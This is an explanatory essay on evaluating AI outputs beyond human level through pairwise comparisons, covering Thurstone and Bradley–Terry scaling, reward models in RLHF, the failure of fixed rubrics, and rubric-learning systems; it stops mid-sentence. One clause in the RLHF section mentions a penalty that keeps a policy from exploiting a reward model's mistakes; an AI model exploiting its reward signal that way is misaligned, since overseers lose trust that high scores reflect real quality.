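# Judging Superhuman Outputs by Comparing Them in Pairs

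## What a pairwise judgement is and how many of them become a score

In a pairwise comparison, a judge looks at two things and says which one is better. Psychologists began using the method in the 1920s to place handwriting and school essays on a scale, chess ratings are calculated with a closely related method, and AI developers use it to train systems on tasks that have no answer key. The judge never has to say how good either thing is or what a perfect one would look like. This matters more as AI systems begin to produce work that no person could have produced. Nobody can demonstrate the ideal result for such work or list in advance everything that would make it good, but someone may still be able to pick the better of two results.

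An *output* is anything an AI system produces that someone wants to evaluate, such as a text, a proof, a plan, a program or a movement. The *judge* is the person or model that evaluates it. A judge can assess a single output against a *criterion*, which is a stated condition or scale ("gives the correct dose", "clarity from 1 to 7"). Or the judge can make a *pairwise judgement*, a statement that one of two outputs is better, overall or in a named respect. Researchers call the model they are training the *policy*, because they treat it as a rule that assigns a probability to each possible answer to a request. To change that rule, training needs a signal that indicates which outputs the policy should produce more often.

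### Three sources of a training signal

An automatic check is the best signal where one exists. A program can determine who won a finished game of Go or run code against tests, and a proof assistant can verify a mathematical proof line by line. These checks don't need a person who could have won the game or found the proof, so the signal stays just as good when the policy passes human level. In *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025) trace the largest gains in reasoning and tool use to training on coding, formal proofs and exams with fixed answers, all of which can be checked automatically.

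Much of what people want from an AI system has no such check. Zhao and colleagues mention research reports, trip planning and creative writing. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, sorted the requests that customers sent to OpenAI's early language models. About 57% were for open-ended writing or brainstorming, and about 18% were for classification or question answering, though these figures cover the customers of only one early service.

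In *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, written in 2021 while she was at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Ajeya Cotra contrasts playing Go with giving health advice. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, probably makes moves that even top players could not reliably recognise as good, but the win or loss at the end of each game was enough to train it. No formula can score health advice in this way. GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, had absorbed a great deal about symptoms and remedies, perhaps enough to advise a sick person better than strangers on Reddit would. But it had only been trained to continue text plausibly, so its advice resembled that of a random internet user. Cotra calls tasks like giving health advice "fuzzy", and asks how people who understand less about an illness than the model does could get the best advice it is able to give.

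The developers could have doctors write a few thousand good answers as demonstrations, then train the policy to imitate them. Imitation training raises the probability of what the doctors wrote. It therefore lowers the probability of other answers, whether worse or better, and gives the policy no signal for improving on the demonstrations.

Models that imitate people can still somewhat outperform them. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, trained a model on transcripts of chess games, and it sometimes played better than every player in the data. This works when the model plays only the moves it considers most probable. Players blunder in different ways, but many of them agree on the sound move, so the model gives that move more weight than any one blunder. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025) adds that a model can also outperform its sources by taking from each specialist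 what that specialist knows best, or by combining pieces of knowledge that its sources never combined. All three methods rely on skill that was already somewhere in the data. The taxonomy does not cover the discovery of new skills, which a superhuman output will often need.

The remaining option is to train on judgements. The policy produces two pieces of health advice, a judge picks one, and training makes the policy more likely to produce advice of that kind. The judge doesn't have to be able to write either piece, so training can take the policy beyond what the judge could demonstrate, provided the judge can still tell which output is better at that level. Cotra did not take this condition for granted, arguing that if a model can exceed what people can recognise as well as what they can demonstrate, it is not obvious how their feedback would draw out its full ability. Most of the disagreement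 about judging superhuman outputs is over how far this condition holds.

### Better than whom

The meaning of "superhuman" depends on which humans a system is compared with. On a scale by Morris and colleagues, reproduced in *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024), a "competent" system must reach at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "expert" one the 90th and a "virtuoso" the 99th. The scale reserves "superhuman" for systems that outperform everyone, such as the board-game program AlphaZero. In 2021, Cotra used the word more loosely, for systems that beat some large and relevant group, such as the online workers whom developers hire to give feedback. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) defines "superintelligence" more strictly, as a system more capable than large organisations of people across a broad range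 of tasks.

An output is superhuman, in the strict sense that matters for judging, if it is better than what the best human expert in the relevant field would produce. If an output falls short of that standard, some expert can do better than the model, and that expert's verdict can be used to check everyone else's. No such expert exists for a superhuman output. A study in which laypeople successfully judge outputs better than laypeople could produce is useful evidence, but about an easier case.

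### Thurstone's law

The idea that many crude judgements can be combined into a measurement comes from Louis Thurstone, a psychologist at the University of Chicago. In his 1927 paper *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, he set out to measure qualities for which no instrument exists, such as the excellence of handwriting. He required only that people be able to judge whether one thing had more or less of the quality than another.

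Thurstone based his scale on people's inconsistency. The same person, comparing the same two specimens on different occasions, does not always pick the same one. Each time someone looks at a specimen, they form an impression of how good it is, and that impression fluctuates around a typical value. Thurstone defined his scale so that the fluctuations form a normal (bell-shaped) curve. In any single comparison, the person picks the specimen that makes the stronger impression at that moment. The closer the typical values of two specimens are, the more often the fluctuations make the worse one win. A specimen that wins 99 comparisons in 100 must therefore be far ahead of its rival, and one that wins 55 in 100 only slightly ahead.

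The law converts the share of comparisons that the first specimen wins into a distance between the two specimens on the scale. The share corresponds to a number of standard deviations from the middle of a normal curve, and the distance is that number multiplied by the spread of the difference between the two impressions. This spread depends on how much each impression fluctuates and on whether they fluctuate together, as when a judge in a generous mood thinks better of both. In Thurstone's simplest version, Case V, all impressions fluctuate equally and independently. If one unit is the spread of a single impression, the spread of the difference is then the square root of 2. A specimen that wins 75% of the time is 0.67 standard deviations above the middle, so it lies 0.95 units above its rival.

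Such a scale measures the judges' impressions rather than correctness, because only those impressions enter the calculation. Thurstone says explicitly in *Three Psychophysical Laws* that the proportions are of similar judgements, not correct ones. If every judge has a weakness for flourishes, then flourishes will raise an output's score, and more comparisons by the same judges will make the scores more precise without removing that bias.

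### The Bradley–Terry model

AI developers mostly use a variant that bears the names of Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo had worked it out in the 1920s to rate chess players, as Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, recount. Each output gets a *latent quality* q, an unobserved number whose job is to explain how often the output wins. The chance that output A beats output B depends only on the difference between their qualities:

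P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(qA − qB)))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference, often written σ(qA − qB). The chance is 50% when the difference is zero and rises towards 100% as qA − qB grows. Thurstone's version uses the normal curve instead. Hamilton and colleagues note that the two usually fit the same data almost equally well.

Suppose judges prefer A to B in 75% of comparisons and B to C in 75%, but nobody has compared A with C. A 75% win rate means odds of 3 to 1, and under the formula the gap in quality is the natural logarithm of the odds, ln 3 = 1.10. The two gaps add up to 2.20, so the model predicts that judges would prefer A to C in 90% of comparisons. Multiplying the odds gives the same result, since 3 to 1 times 3 to 1 is 9 to 1. (Thurstone's Case V would give 91%.) Chess ratings use the same formula in other units. On the Elo scale, 400 points stand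 for odds of 10 to 1, so a gap of ln 3 is about 191 points, and A is about 382 points above C.

With real data, the verdicts never fit together this neatly, so a computer searches for the set of qualities that makes the observed verdicts most probable. Judges don't have to compare every pair, but however the outputs are split into two groups, some member of each group must have beaten some member of the other at least once. Otherwise the estimates go to infinity. If a new system's outputs win every comparison with human work, those comparisons show that they are better but set no upper limit on how much better. To place them on the scale, judges have to compare them with each other, or with something else that sometimes beats them.

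Long chains of inference are also fragile where win rates are close to 0 or 100%. *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (2024) analyses this sensitivity. If A beats B 99% of the time and B beats C 2% of the time, the odds multiply to about 2 to 1, so A should beat C in 67% of comparisons. But if the fitted model puts A's chance against B at 99.99%, its prediction for A against C rises to 99.5%, and if it puts that chance at 98.01%, the prediction falls to 50%. An error of one percentage point, too small to notice when comparing A with B, can therefore determine whether A looks much better than C or no better.

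*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists four assumptions behind the Bradley–Terry model: preferences are transitive (if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C), a single number for each output determines them, only the difference between two numbers counts, and each verdict is independent of the others and of who gave it. Real judges often violate these assumptions, but the fit produces scores even when no single quality lay behind the choices. For example, A might beat B, B beat C, and C beat A, each 70% of the time, perhaps because a different feature stands out in each pair. With equally many comparisons of each pair, the best fit gives all three outputs the same score and predicts 50% for every pair, which is wrong for all of them. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) shows that with enough data, the fit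 settles on the Bradley–Terry model closest to the real preferences, where the pairs compared most often count most towards closeness.

### From verdicts to a trained policy

During training, the policy will produce new outputs that nobody has compared, so scores for a fixed set of outputs are not enough. Developers therefore train a *reward model*, which learns to predict the judges' verdicts and can then score new outputs. It is usually a language model with an extra layer that converts its internal state into one number. In the book chapter *Reward Modeling*, Lambert compares its role to that of the environment in ordinary reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error from rewards. The reward model does for a language model what the game does for a Go program, except that its rewards are predictions of how people would judge the output.

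For each pair that a judge has compared, the reward model gives the winner a score r(winner) and the loser a score r(loser). Training reduces the loss

−log σ(r(winner) − r(loser))

which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the Bradley–Terry formula gave to the verdict. The loss is small when the scores already favoured the output that won, and large when they favoured the other one.

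| Predicted chance that the higher-scoring output wins | Gap in score | Elo points | Loss if it wins | Loss if it loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 75% | 1.10 | 191 | 0.29 | 1.39 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 382 | 0.11 | 2.30 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 798 | 0.01 | 4.61 |

The last two columns show what limits the gap between scores. If judges choose A over B three times in four, a gap of 4.60 gives almost no loss on the three verdicts for A but a large loss on the one for B. The average loss is lowest at a gap of exactly ln 3. The disagreement among verdicts therefore sets the distance between scores, as it did on Thurstone's scale.

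The whole procedure goes by the name of reinforcement learning from human feedback. Researchers first developed it on Atari games and simulated robots, one of which learned a backflip in 2017. Ouyang and colleagues applied it to GPT-3 in three steps, with about 40 contractors as demonstrators and judges:

1. The contractors wrote good answers to some of about 13,000 prompts, and the developers trained the policy to imitate these answers. This gave them a policy whose outputs were worth comparing.
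2. For some 33,000 prompts, the policy produced several answers each, and the contractors ranked between four and nine of them at a time. A ranking of four contains 6 pairs and a ranking of nine contains 36, so each sitting yielded many verdicts. The developers trained the reward model on these.
3. The policy answered about 31,000 further prompts, the reward model scored every answer, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm shifted the policy towards answers with higher scores. A penalty for straying too far from the step-one policy kept it from exploiting the reward model's mistakes.

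Developers can repeat the second and third steps with fresh comparisons of the improved policy's outputs. In this experiment, judges preferred the final policy's answers to those of the imitation-only policy about 73% of the time, a gap of roughly 1.0 in latent quality. This is direct evidence that comparisons add something to demonstrations, but it isn't evidence about superhuman outputs, because the contractors could have written decent answers to most of these prompts themselves. Two contractors also gave the same verdict only about 73% of the time.

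### What the comparisons leave out

People often find it easier to choose between two outputs than to give each a consistent mark, but comparisons provide less information. For one thing, the resulting scores have no zero point. Adding 5 to the score of every answer to a given prompt leaves the differences between them unchanged, so the predictions and the loss don't change either. The number added can even differ from prompt to prompt, so a score of 3 for a poem and 2 for an answer to a tax question do not mean that the poem was better. Ouyang and colleagues had to choose a zero themselves, and shifted the scale so that the contractors' own demonstrations scored 0 on average.

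For the same reason, the scores don't show whether an output is acceptable. If two pieces of health advice are both dangerous, the judge picks the less dangerous one, and it enters the data as a winner. Ten terrible answers and ten excellent ones can produce the same set of scores. A "tie" button does not help, because tied outputs may be equally good or equally bad. Absolute quality has to be measured separately. Ouyang and colleagues did this by asking judges to rate single answers from 1 to 7 and to mark whether each one gave harmful advice.

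A single verdict also doesn't show how much better the preferred output is. When judges waver, their win rates give some indication, but a judge who always prefers A to B leaves the same record whether A is slightly or vastly better. Zhao and colleagues show how this can mislead training. In an example patterned on theirs, with illustrative numbers, a policy cannot tell three kinds of question apart and must use one strategy for all of them. Strategy A is worth 1 on the first two kinds and 0 on the third, while strategy C is worth 0.9 on all three. Judges prefer A to C on two of the three kinds, so A comes out ahead, although its total value is 2 and C's is 2.7. Zhao and colleagues also prove that every training method that relies on comparisons alone can fall short in this way, even with unlimited, error-free verdicts, and that the possible shortfall grows with the number of strategies the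 policy has to choose from. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) also concludes that no such method can always find the best model. These are worst-case results, which show that every such method fails on some set of values but not how often real tasks have such values.

Finally, the verdict does not include the reasons for it. Lambert's 2026 lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* lists what a reward model combines into one number: helpfulness, honesty, tone, format, length and taste, along with the judge's psychology and culture and the design of the screen showing the choice. The selection of pairs also limits what the model can learn. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that if all the losing answers in the data are obviously bad, the reward model may learn to prefer a certain format without learning anything about subtle truthfulness. Developers can remove some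 of the ambiguity by asking for a verdict on one named quality, such as accuracy. But a judge who picks the first of two treatment plans as "more accurate" may have checked the dose or may just have trusted the plan with more citations, and the data will show only that the first plan won.

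## Why criteria written in advance fail above human level

A rubric, which is a list of criteria with points or weights, would preserve some of the reasons that a bare verdict leaves out. People usually write it before they see the outputs. For a treatment plan, a rubric might give 4 points for a correct dose, 3 for checking interactions with other drugs, 2 for naming the warning signs that should bring the patient back, and 1 for plain language. A plan that scores 7 comes with a record of where it lost the other 3 points. Examiners have long marked work this way, and developers now use rubrics to test and train AI systems.

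The argument against relying on rubrics for superhuman outputs runs as follows:

1. The authors of a rubric choose its dimensions, weights and thresholds before the outputs exist.
2. They choose them from their experience of work that people have produced.
3. Work better than any person's may be better in a respect they did not list, may balance the listed respects differently, or may go beyond the level at which they stopped awarding points.
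4. Above human level, therefore, a rubric may give equal scores to outputs of unequal quality, or a lower score to the better one.

*The Superalignment of Superhuman Intelligence with Large Language Models* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) makes much the same claim about evaluation metrics in general, arguing that they cannot reflect the quality of texts from models that have surpassed people. It is a position paper and does not test the claim. Each premise is partly right.

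### How far the premises hold

Some criteria are general enough to apply at any level of skill. For example, a rubric could require only that a plan give the patient the best chance of recovery. But the judge would still have to work out which plan does that, which is the hard part. The argument therefore applies mainly to specific criteria, which save the judge work.

People who have only seen human-level work can still set goals above that level. An engineer can ask for a battery with twice the capacity of any existing one without knowing how to build it. Criteria that measure a result, like the score at the end of a Go game, keep working above human level as long as someone can take the measurement. But the engineer cannot list from experience the design features that such a battery will have. Rubrics for reports, plans and advice mostly list features, because nobody can measure the result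 in time.

A superhuman output can also be the familiar kind of work done faster or with fewer mistakes, rather than work that differs in unforeseen ways. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished calculations from specialists across theoretical physics. A world expert in the relevant area could typically do one in a day or less, but probably no physicist could attempt more than a fraction of the 50. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, using web search and its own scripts, got 49 right. Its range exceeded any individual's, yet the graders could still assess it by one familiar criterion, whether the final answer was correct. Even so, they made grading errors at first because some of their reference answers were wrong.

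### Four ways to fail

Suppose two treatment plans both earn 10 out of 10 on the rubric above. Both check for drug interactions, but one finds only the two that any pharmacist would know, while the other also finds a rare and dangerous one. A doctor who reads them side by side immediately prefers the more thorough plan. The rubric gives both plans the full 3 points for interactions because its writers set the top mark at the level good human work usually reaches. They could raise it only if they knew what a better check would look like.

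General criteria can stop being useful even for work within the human range. Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, had AI systems write long research reports, discarded those with obvious errors or disorganised citations, and kept the best two for each question. Experts then chose the better one. A general rubric that people had written for research reports agreed with the experts on 48.78% of the pairs, slightly worse than tossing a coin. The rubric would probably have done better if the weak reports had stayed in, since the filter removed the faults that general criteria catch most easily. The low agreement could have arisen because both reports scored near the rubric's maximum, or because the experts judged by qualities the rubric did not mention.

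A missing dimension can do more damage than a ceiling. A treatment plan might explain how to recognise within days that the treatment is not working, and what to switch to. If no criterion covers this, the explanation earns no points. If it also makes the plan harder to read and loses it the point for plain language, the better plan scores 9 and its rival scores 10. Adding criteria helps only with the qualities that someone thinks of. In *Open Rubric System*, Jia, Yang and colleagues (2026) say they abandoned fixed rubrics because which dimensions matter depends on the two answers being compared.

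A rubric can also list the right dimensions but weigh them wrongly. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, chose moves to maximise its probability of winning. It would take a 99% chance of winning by a point and a half over an 80% chance of winning by 20 points. Some of its moves therefore looked slack, and commentators took them for mistakes. A rubric that gave points for both the safety and the size of a lead would have covered everything relevant, but if it gave too much weight to size, it would have marked those moves down. That weight might suit human players, because a large lead protects them if they blunder later, but a program that seldom blunders has less need of that protection.

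The remaining fault is a wrong answer key, which Chandra and colleagues encountered in their own study. They first recorded several more failures for GPT-6 Astra than the one in their final results. They then consulted the specialists who had contributed the problems and found subtle errors in the specialists' solutions. Once the specialists corrected these, the model's answer was right in every such case. Grading by the original key would have penalized the model for correct answers and given credit to any system that repeated the specialists' mistakes. Two other problems had not fully specified their conventions, so the graders had to accept more than one answer. The single problem that no model solved involved, by Chandra and colleagues' account, some play on the terms in its wording.

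In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) found the same fault on a much larger scale. Physicists, most of them at Yale, audited six physics benchmarks and traced each apparent failure to the model, the grading program, or the question and its official solution. For the three benchmarks drawn from published exercises, they examined 152 cases and blamed the model in only four. One grading program gave no credit for a rope tension of P/(3√6) because the answer key listed the equivalent √6P/18. On the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-written questions, the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol rose from 47.3% to 78.7% after corrections.

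That rise somewhat overstates the effect of the wrong keys, because the corrected score covers only 116 of the original 202 questions. On four of the six benchmarks, including this one, the auditors checked only questions where the grader had rejected every attempt by the model, so they would have missed any error in a key that the model also made.

Physicists can find such mistakes by redoing a calculation, but someone who writes a marking scheme for health advice can discover that a "required" recommendation was bad only by waiting to see what happens to patients.

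### Move 37 and the chess formula

Board games make good test cases because the result eventually shows whose assessment was better. In the second game in Seoul, AlphaGo's move 37 put a stone on the fifth line from the edge, where traditional teaching would have favoured the third or fourth. Hassabis (2026), who leads Google DeepMind, recalls in *From games to biology and beyond* that professional commentators first thought the move was a mistake. He calls it decisive because about a hundred moves later the stone was exactly where AlphaGo needed it. After the match, Google estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would have played it.

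That figure measures how unusual the move was, and most moves that players almost never choose are bad. Lee also found a strong move that Google estimated was just as unlikely, move 78 in the fourth game, and it led to his only win. AlphaGo's win doesn't prove that move 37 decided the game. One professional analyst admired Lee's reply and thought the advantage changed hands several times afterwards. Still, the commentators' first impression was a poor guide to the move's value, and a rubric based on accepted opening principles would have misjudged it too.

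Move 37 is as much a problem for human comparisons as it is for rubrics. The commentators weren't using a rubric, but their sense of good play came from the same human games as the written principles. If they had been asked to choose between move 37 and a conventional move, those who thought move 37 was a mistake would presumably have chosen the conventional one.

Comparing outputs lets a judge notice a quality that nobody listed, but only if the judge can perceive it. Even halfway through that game, the professionals could not tell who was ahead. Huang and colleagues expect that, in general, experts may no longer be able to tell reliably which of two responses is better once a model surpasses them. More time to think sometimes helps. Fan Hui, a professional who had lost to AlphaGo the previous October, was also surprised by the move but soon came to find it beautiful.

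Chess offers a cleaner test, because programmers wrote their criteria down and then replaced them. Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, looks many moves ahead and estimates how good each resulting position is for the player. For years it made this estimate with a formula its developers wrote by hand, which was in effect a rubric for positions. The formula added up weighted terms such as the value of the remaining pieces, the safety of the king and the structure of the pawns.

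In 2020 the developers tried a small neural network in place of the handwritten formula. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* reports a test of 60,000 fast games, in which the version with the network won 24,193, lost 8,543 and drew the rest. Its average score was 63%, a lead of about 93 Elo points. The lead later grew to about 250 points, and Stockfish dropped the handwritten formula altogether in version 16.1.

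The people who wrote the formula had evidently missed dimensions or misjudged weights that matter in strong play. But the network learned from evaluations that the program itself had calculated for millions of positions by looking ahead, not from people comparing positions. The episode is therefore evidence against handwritten criteria, but it doesn't support human comparisons.

The forum thread *Stockfish removes classical evaluation* also includes a point in favour of handwritten criteria. A contributor to a related program objected that the old formula, though weaker, still played better than any human. Criteria based on human knowledge of chess were thus enough for superhuman play, because the program applied them to positions far deeper in the game than a person could reach, and this search made up for much of what they lacked. A rubric can therefore help produce superhuman work without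 capturing everything about it, at least where a search can look ahead and real games show which changes to the formula improve play.

### What rubrics are good for

The same contributor complained that the network is a black box, whereas a person could recognise each of the dozen or so factors in the old formula and switch it on or off. Other rubrics offer the same advantage. If a rubric ranks the wrong treatment plan first, the people who wrote it can find the responsible criterion, argue about it and change it. Chandra and colleagues could correct their grading only because they had a written answer to compare with the model's. If their specialists had recorded only that they preferred one derivation to another, there would have been no written error to find.

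Rubrics can also set a minimum. A comparison only ranks one output above another, even if both are dangerous. A criterion such as "the dose is below the toxic limit" can be checked on a single plan, and it usually remains a sensible requirement however good the rest of the plan is. Score ceilings don't matter for a rubric used only as a minimum, because nobody uses it to rank the outputs that pass.

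*Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how a minimum requirement can also prevent a wrong choice between two answers. A user remarked that wars cause death and suffering, then asked whether a thumb war is violent, physically or psychologically. A rival machine judge praised the detail of an answer about armed conflict and preferred it to one about the game. The paper's system, Rubric-ARM, first wrote a rubric with the hard rule that an answer must address thumb wars, then correctly chose the answer about the game.

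Finally, rubrics have worked as rewards in training, though general ones have helped only a little. Lv and colleagues trained the same research system with several kinds of rubric and tested it on a benchmark of 100 research questions. The system scored 41.8 without this training, 42.9 after training on the general rubric written by people, and 43.4 after training on rubrics that GPT-5 wrote separately for each question. Machine judges gave these scores, also by marking fixed qualities such as depth and readability, so the benchmark would miss any improvement in other qualities.

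### Criteria drawn from comparisons

Much larger gains came from rubrics based on comparisons. Three systems published in 2026 do this, at different points in the process.

The Open Rubric System, from a team at Alibaba, writes its criteria after the answers are written. A language model reads the request and two answers, and lists the important differences between them. It turns these into a short, weighted rubric and marks the pair on each criterion from −2 (the first answer is clearly worse) to 2 (the first answer is clearly better). A weighted average of the marks gives the verdict. Separate checks cover whatever can be tested on a single answer, such as a word limit. The model runs every comparison in both orders, and if the two verdicts contradict each other, the pair counts as a tie.

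The model follows a fixed set of general principles when it writes these rubrics. Experts drafted the principles, and an automatic search then added, deleted and reworded them, keeping the versions that most often led to the same verdicts as humans on about 2,000 pairs. Jia and colleagues removed parts of the system one at a time to find out which mattered. They measured the results on RewardBench 2, which covers chat, reasoning and safety, and on about 1,200 human preferences in Chinese.

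| How the judge worked | RewardBench 2 (%) | Chinese preferences (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Experts' first draft of the principles | 85.4 | 74.6 |
| Each answer scored separately | 86.1 | 76.2 |
| Criteria written from the request alone | 86.2 | 75.5 |
| Both answers visible, differences not listed | 88.9 | 80.6 |
| Full system | 90.7 | 82.3 |

Writing the criteria before seeing the answers lowered accuracy by 4.5 percentage points on one test and 6.8 on the other. This comparison is close to a direct test of the argument against advance criteria, because the underlying model was the same and mainly the timing changed. The results support the argument, but the effect is moderate, and advance criteria still led to the right verdict in most cases. Both tests also used answers of ordinary quality. The drop should be larger above human level if unforeseen qualities are more common there, but nobody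 has measured this.

The system also worked better as a training reward. Jia and colleagues trained three policies, which they scored on five benchmarks. The policy trained with an ordinary reward model averaged 68.4, the one trained with their principles applied to single answers averaged 69.4, and the one trained with the full pairwise system averaged 71.3. Compared with the ordinary reward model, the full system raised the score on JudgeMark, which tests how well a model judges writing, from 43.8 to 54.4, but lowered the score on EQ-Bench, which tests emotional understanding, by a point.

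Like older methods, Rubric-ARM writes the rubric from the request alone, but it learns how to write it from comparisons. One model writes the rubric, and a second uses it to pick the better of two answers. Both are trained on pairs whose preferred answer is already known. Xu and colleagues first hold the rubric writer fixed and train the judge to pick the preferred answers. They then hold the judge fixed and train the writer to produce rubrics that lead the judge to those answers, and repeat the cycle. Across a range of tests, the untrained model averaged 58.9, an earlier system whose two parts had learned separately by imitation averaged 70.1, and Rubric-ARM averaged 74.8. When Rubric-ARM provided the reward for training another model, that model's average rose from 46.8 to 55.4. With RM-R1, a rival judge trained to reason before giving a verdict, it reached 52.3.

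Lv and colleagues applied a similar idea to research reports, using verdicts from human experts. They recruited 16 people with at least a master's degree and collected 5,651 comparisons, each with votes from three of them. Their rubric-writing model is given only the question and produces weighted criteria. A judge model marks both reports from 1 to 10 on each criterion, and the rubric-writing model is rewarded if the experts' favourite scores higher overall. On held-out pairs, the trained model's rubrics picked the experts' favourite 65.68% of the time, compared with 60.80% for rubrics that GPT-5 wrote without this training and 48.78% for the general rubric. The research system trained on the learned rubrics scored 49.3, compared with 42.9 with the general rubric.

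An accuracy of 65.68% is not far below the rate at which two experts gave the same verdict on a pair, which was 71.4%. All three experts agreed on 57.8% of the pairs. Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance level and 1 when everyone agrees, was 0.428. It was higher for law (0.503) than for the arts (0.348).

Lv and colleagues treat 71.4% as a practical upper limit for any rubric trained on these verdicts, but the limit could be higher. The rubric has to predict the majority of three votes, which is usually steadier than a single vote. If experts leaned equally strongly on every pair, a rubric that always predicted which output they favored would match the majority about 92% of the time. The limit falls to 71.4% only if experts are equally likely to choose either output on some pairs and are unanimous on all the others. The agreement figures fit both cases, so we can't tell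 from them how much room for improvement is left.

### Which comes first

All three systems judge a rubric by whether it picks the output in each pair that people preferred or that existing labels mark as better. When a rubric conflicts with one of these verdicts, training changes the rubric. To that extent, the repairs put the comparison first and use criteria to summarise many comparisons and apply them to new cases.

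But written criteria also improved the comparisons. Lv and colleagues found that a mid-sized model agreed with experts about which report was better 54.53% of the time when asked directly, and 58.54% of the time when it wrote a rubric first, without special training. GPT-5 gained less than a point from the same step. Xu and colleagues saw an average rise from 64.9 to 71.3 when they gave a commercial model a rubric to judge by, although a different model wrote the rubric and may account for some of the gain. These were all machine judges, and people may not benefit in the same way.

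The Open Rubric System also makes some decisions in advance, because its general principles, including which faults are unacceptable, stay fixed while it judges. If a new answer has a quality that the principles do not cover, the judge can list it as a difference and still give it little weight. Choosing criteria late is also risky, because a judge that already favours an answer can pick the criteria on which that answer wins. Running the comparison in both orders exposes a bias towards whichever answer comes first, but not a bias towards confident prose.

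Rubric-ARM and the research-report system write their criteria before seeing the answers, so they can still miss an unforeseen quality unless they learned from earlier pairs to look for something similar. Learning from pairs is also only as reliable as the verdicts on those pairs. A rubric writer trained on the commentators' first reactions to move 37 would have learned to mark the move down.

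## Whether comparing is more reliable than scoring

Training a rubric writer on comparisons makes sense only if comparisons are better evidence than the scores judges give to one output at a time. Psychologists since Thurstone have believed that they are, and AI developers mostly adopted this belief from them. Until recently, few people had tested it on expert work.

### Why comparing should be easier

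Paul Christiano, one of the researchers who developed training from human feedback, gave the main argument in *Optimizing with comparisons*, an essay on the website Arbital. He imagined rating an AI system's actions from 0 to 1 and found that he often had no absolute sense of how good an option was. His opinion depended on what the system was capable of and what else it could have done.

Ratings used for training must be both sensitive and consistent. If a judge gives two treatment plans 0.8 when one is slightly better, training won't favour the better plan. If the judge gives the better plan 0.80 on Monday and the worse one 0.83 on Friday, training will favour the worse plan. These requirements conflict, because a coarse scale is easy to apply consistently but hides small differences, while a fine scale shows those differences but also picks up small shifts in the judge's standards. A judge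 who compares two plans doesn't need to remember how earlier plans were scored.

Christiano adds that noisy ratings bring in errors that a direct comparison would avoid. Suppose a doctor's standards drift from day to day with a standard deviation of 1 point, and each reading of a plan adds a separate error of 0.5 points. One plan is really 1 point better than another. If the doctor scores them on different days, the better plan gets the higher score about 74% of the time. If the doctor reads them together, the drift affects both equally and cancels out, and the better plan wins about 92% of the time. (Scoring both plans in one sitting would also cancel the drift between them, but not between them and last week's plans.)

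Scores from different judges are even harder to combine. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), experts rated aesthetic quality from 1 to 5. The harshest expert's average was 2.30 and the most generous expert's was 3.65, and the share of 1s and 5s in each expert's ratings ranged from 10% to 81%. When experts compared pairs instead, their individual rankings had correlations with the consensus of 0.78 to 0.92, up from 0.71 to 0.87 with ratings. The improvement is modest, given how differently the experts used the scale.

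Scores can also bunch together near the top. *Before the Action* (2026) tested language models on proposing hypotheses. In the scientific fields, between 95% and 98% of rubric scores were 4 or higher out of 5, but head-to-head comparisons still separated the models by hundreds of rating points. Such wide gaps show only that the judges consistently preferred some models to others, which doesn't prove that the comparisons put the models in the right order.

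### When a score's extra information is worth having

One objection is that scores seem to contain everything a comparison does, plus the size of the gap, since two scores already show which output was rated higher. If so, converting scores into comparisons could only lose information.

Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) showed in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* that the objection fails for people. They ran seven tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, with 100 people per task. Some people gave a number for each item, such as the distance between two cities. Others saw the items in pairs and picked the one with the larger number. The researchers then converted the numbers into orderings and counted how often each group got the order wrong.

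| Task | Wrong order, comparing | Wrong order, scoring | Median time, comparing | Median time, scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Spelling mistakes in a paragraph | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
| Relevance of search results | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |
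| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Quality of advertising taglines | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |

The taglines and search results had no correct answers, so for those two tasks the percentages are how often people disagreed with each other. People did better by comparing on all seven tasks, and took less time. They evidently don't compare by first scoring each item in their heads, because then the two error rates should have been about the same. For example, someone may not know how many miles separate two cities but still know that another pair is farther apart.

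The advantage was smallest for taglines, which are the closest of the seven tasks to the open-ended writing that AI systems produce.

Being right more often about the order isn't enough to make comparing the better method, because each comparison yields only one of two answers, whereas a score can take many values. Shah and colleagues worked out when the lower noise makes up for this. Suppose judges give n answers about d items. If the random error in a score has variance σ_c², the average squared error in the estimated quality of an item is dσ_c²/n. For comparisons under Thurstone's model, with noise variance σ_o², the error is some multiple of dσ_o²/n. The number of items and the number of answers enter both expressions in the same way, so they cancel. The follow-up paper *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) states the resulting condition for comparisons to win:

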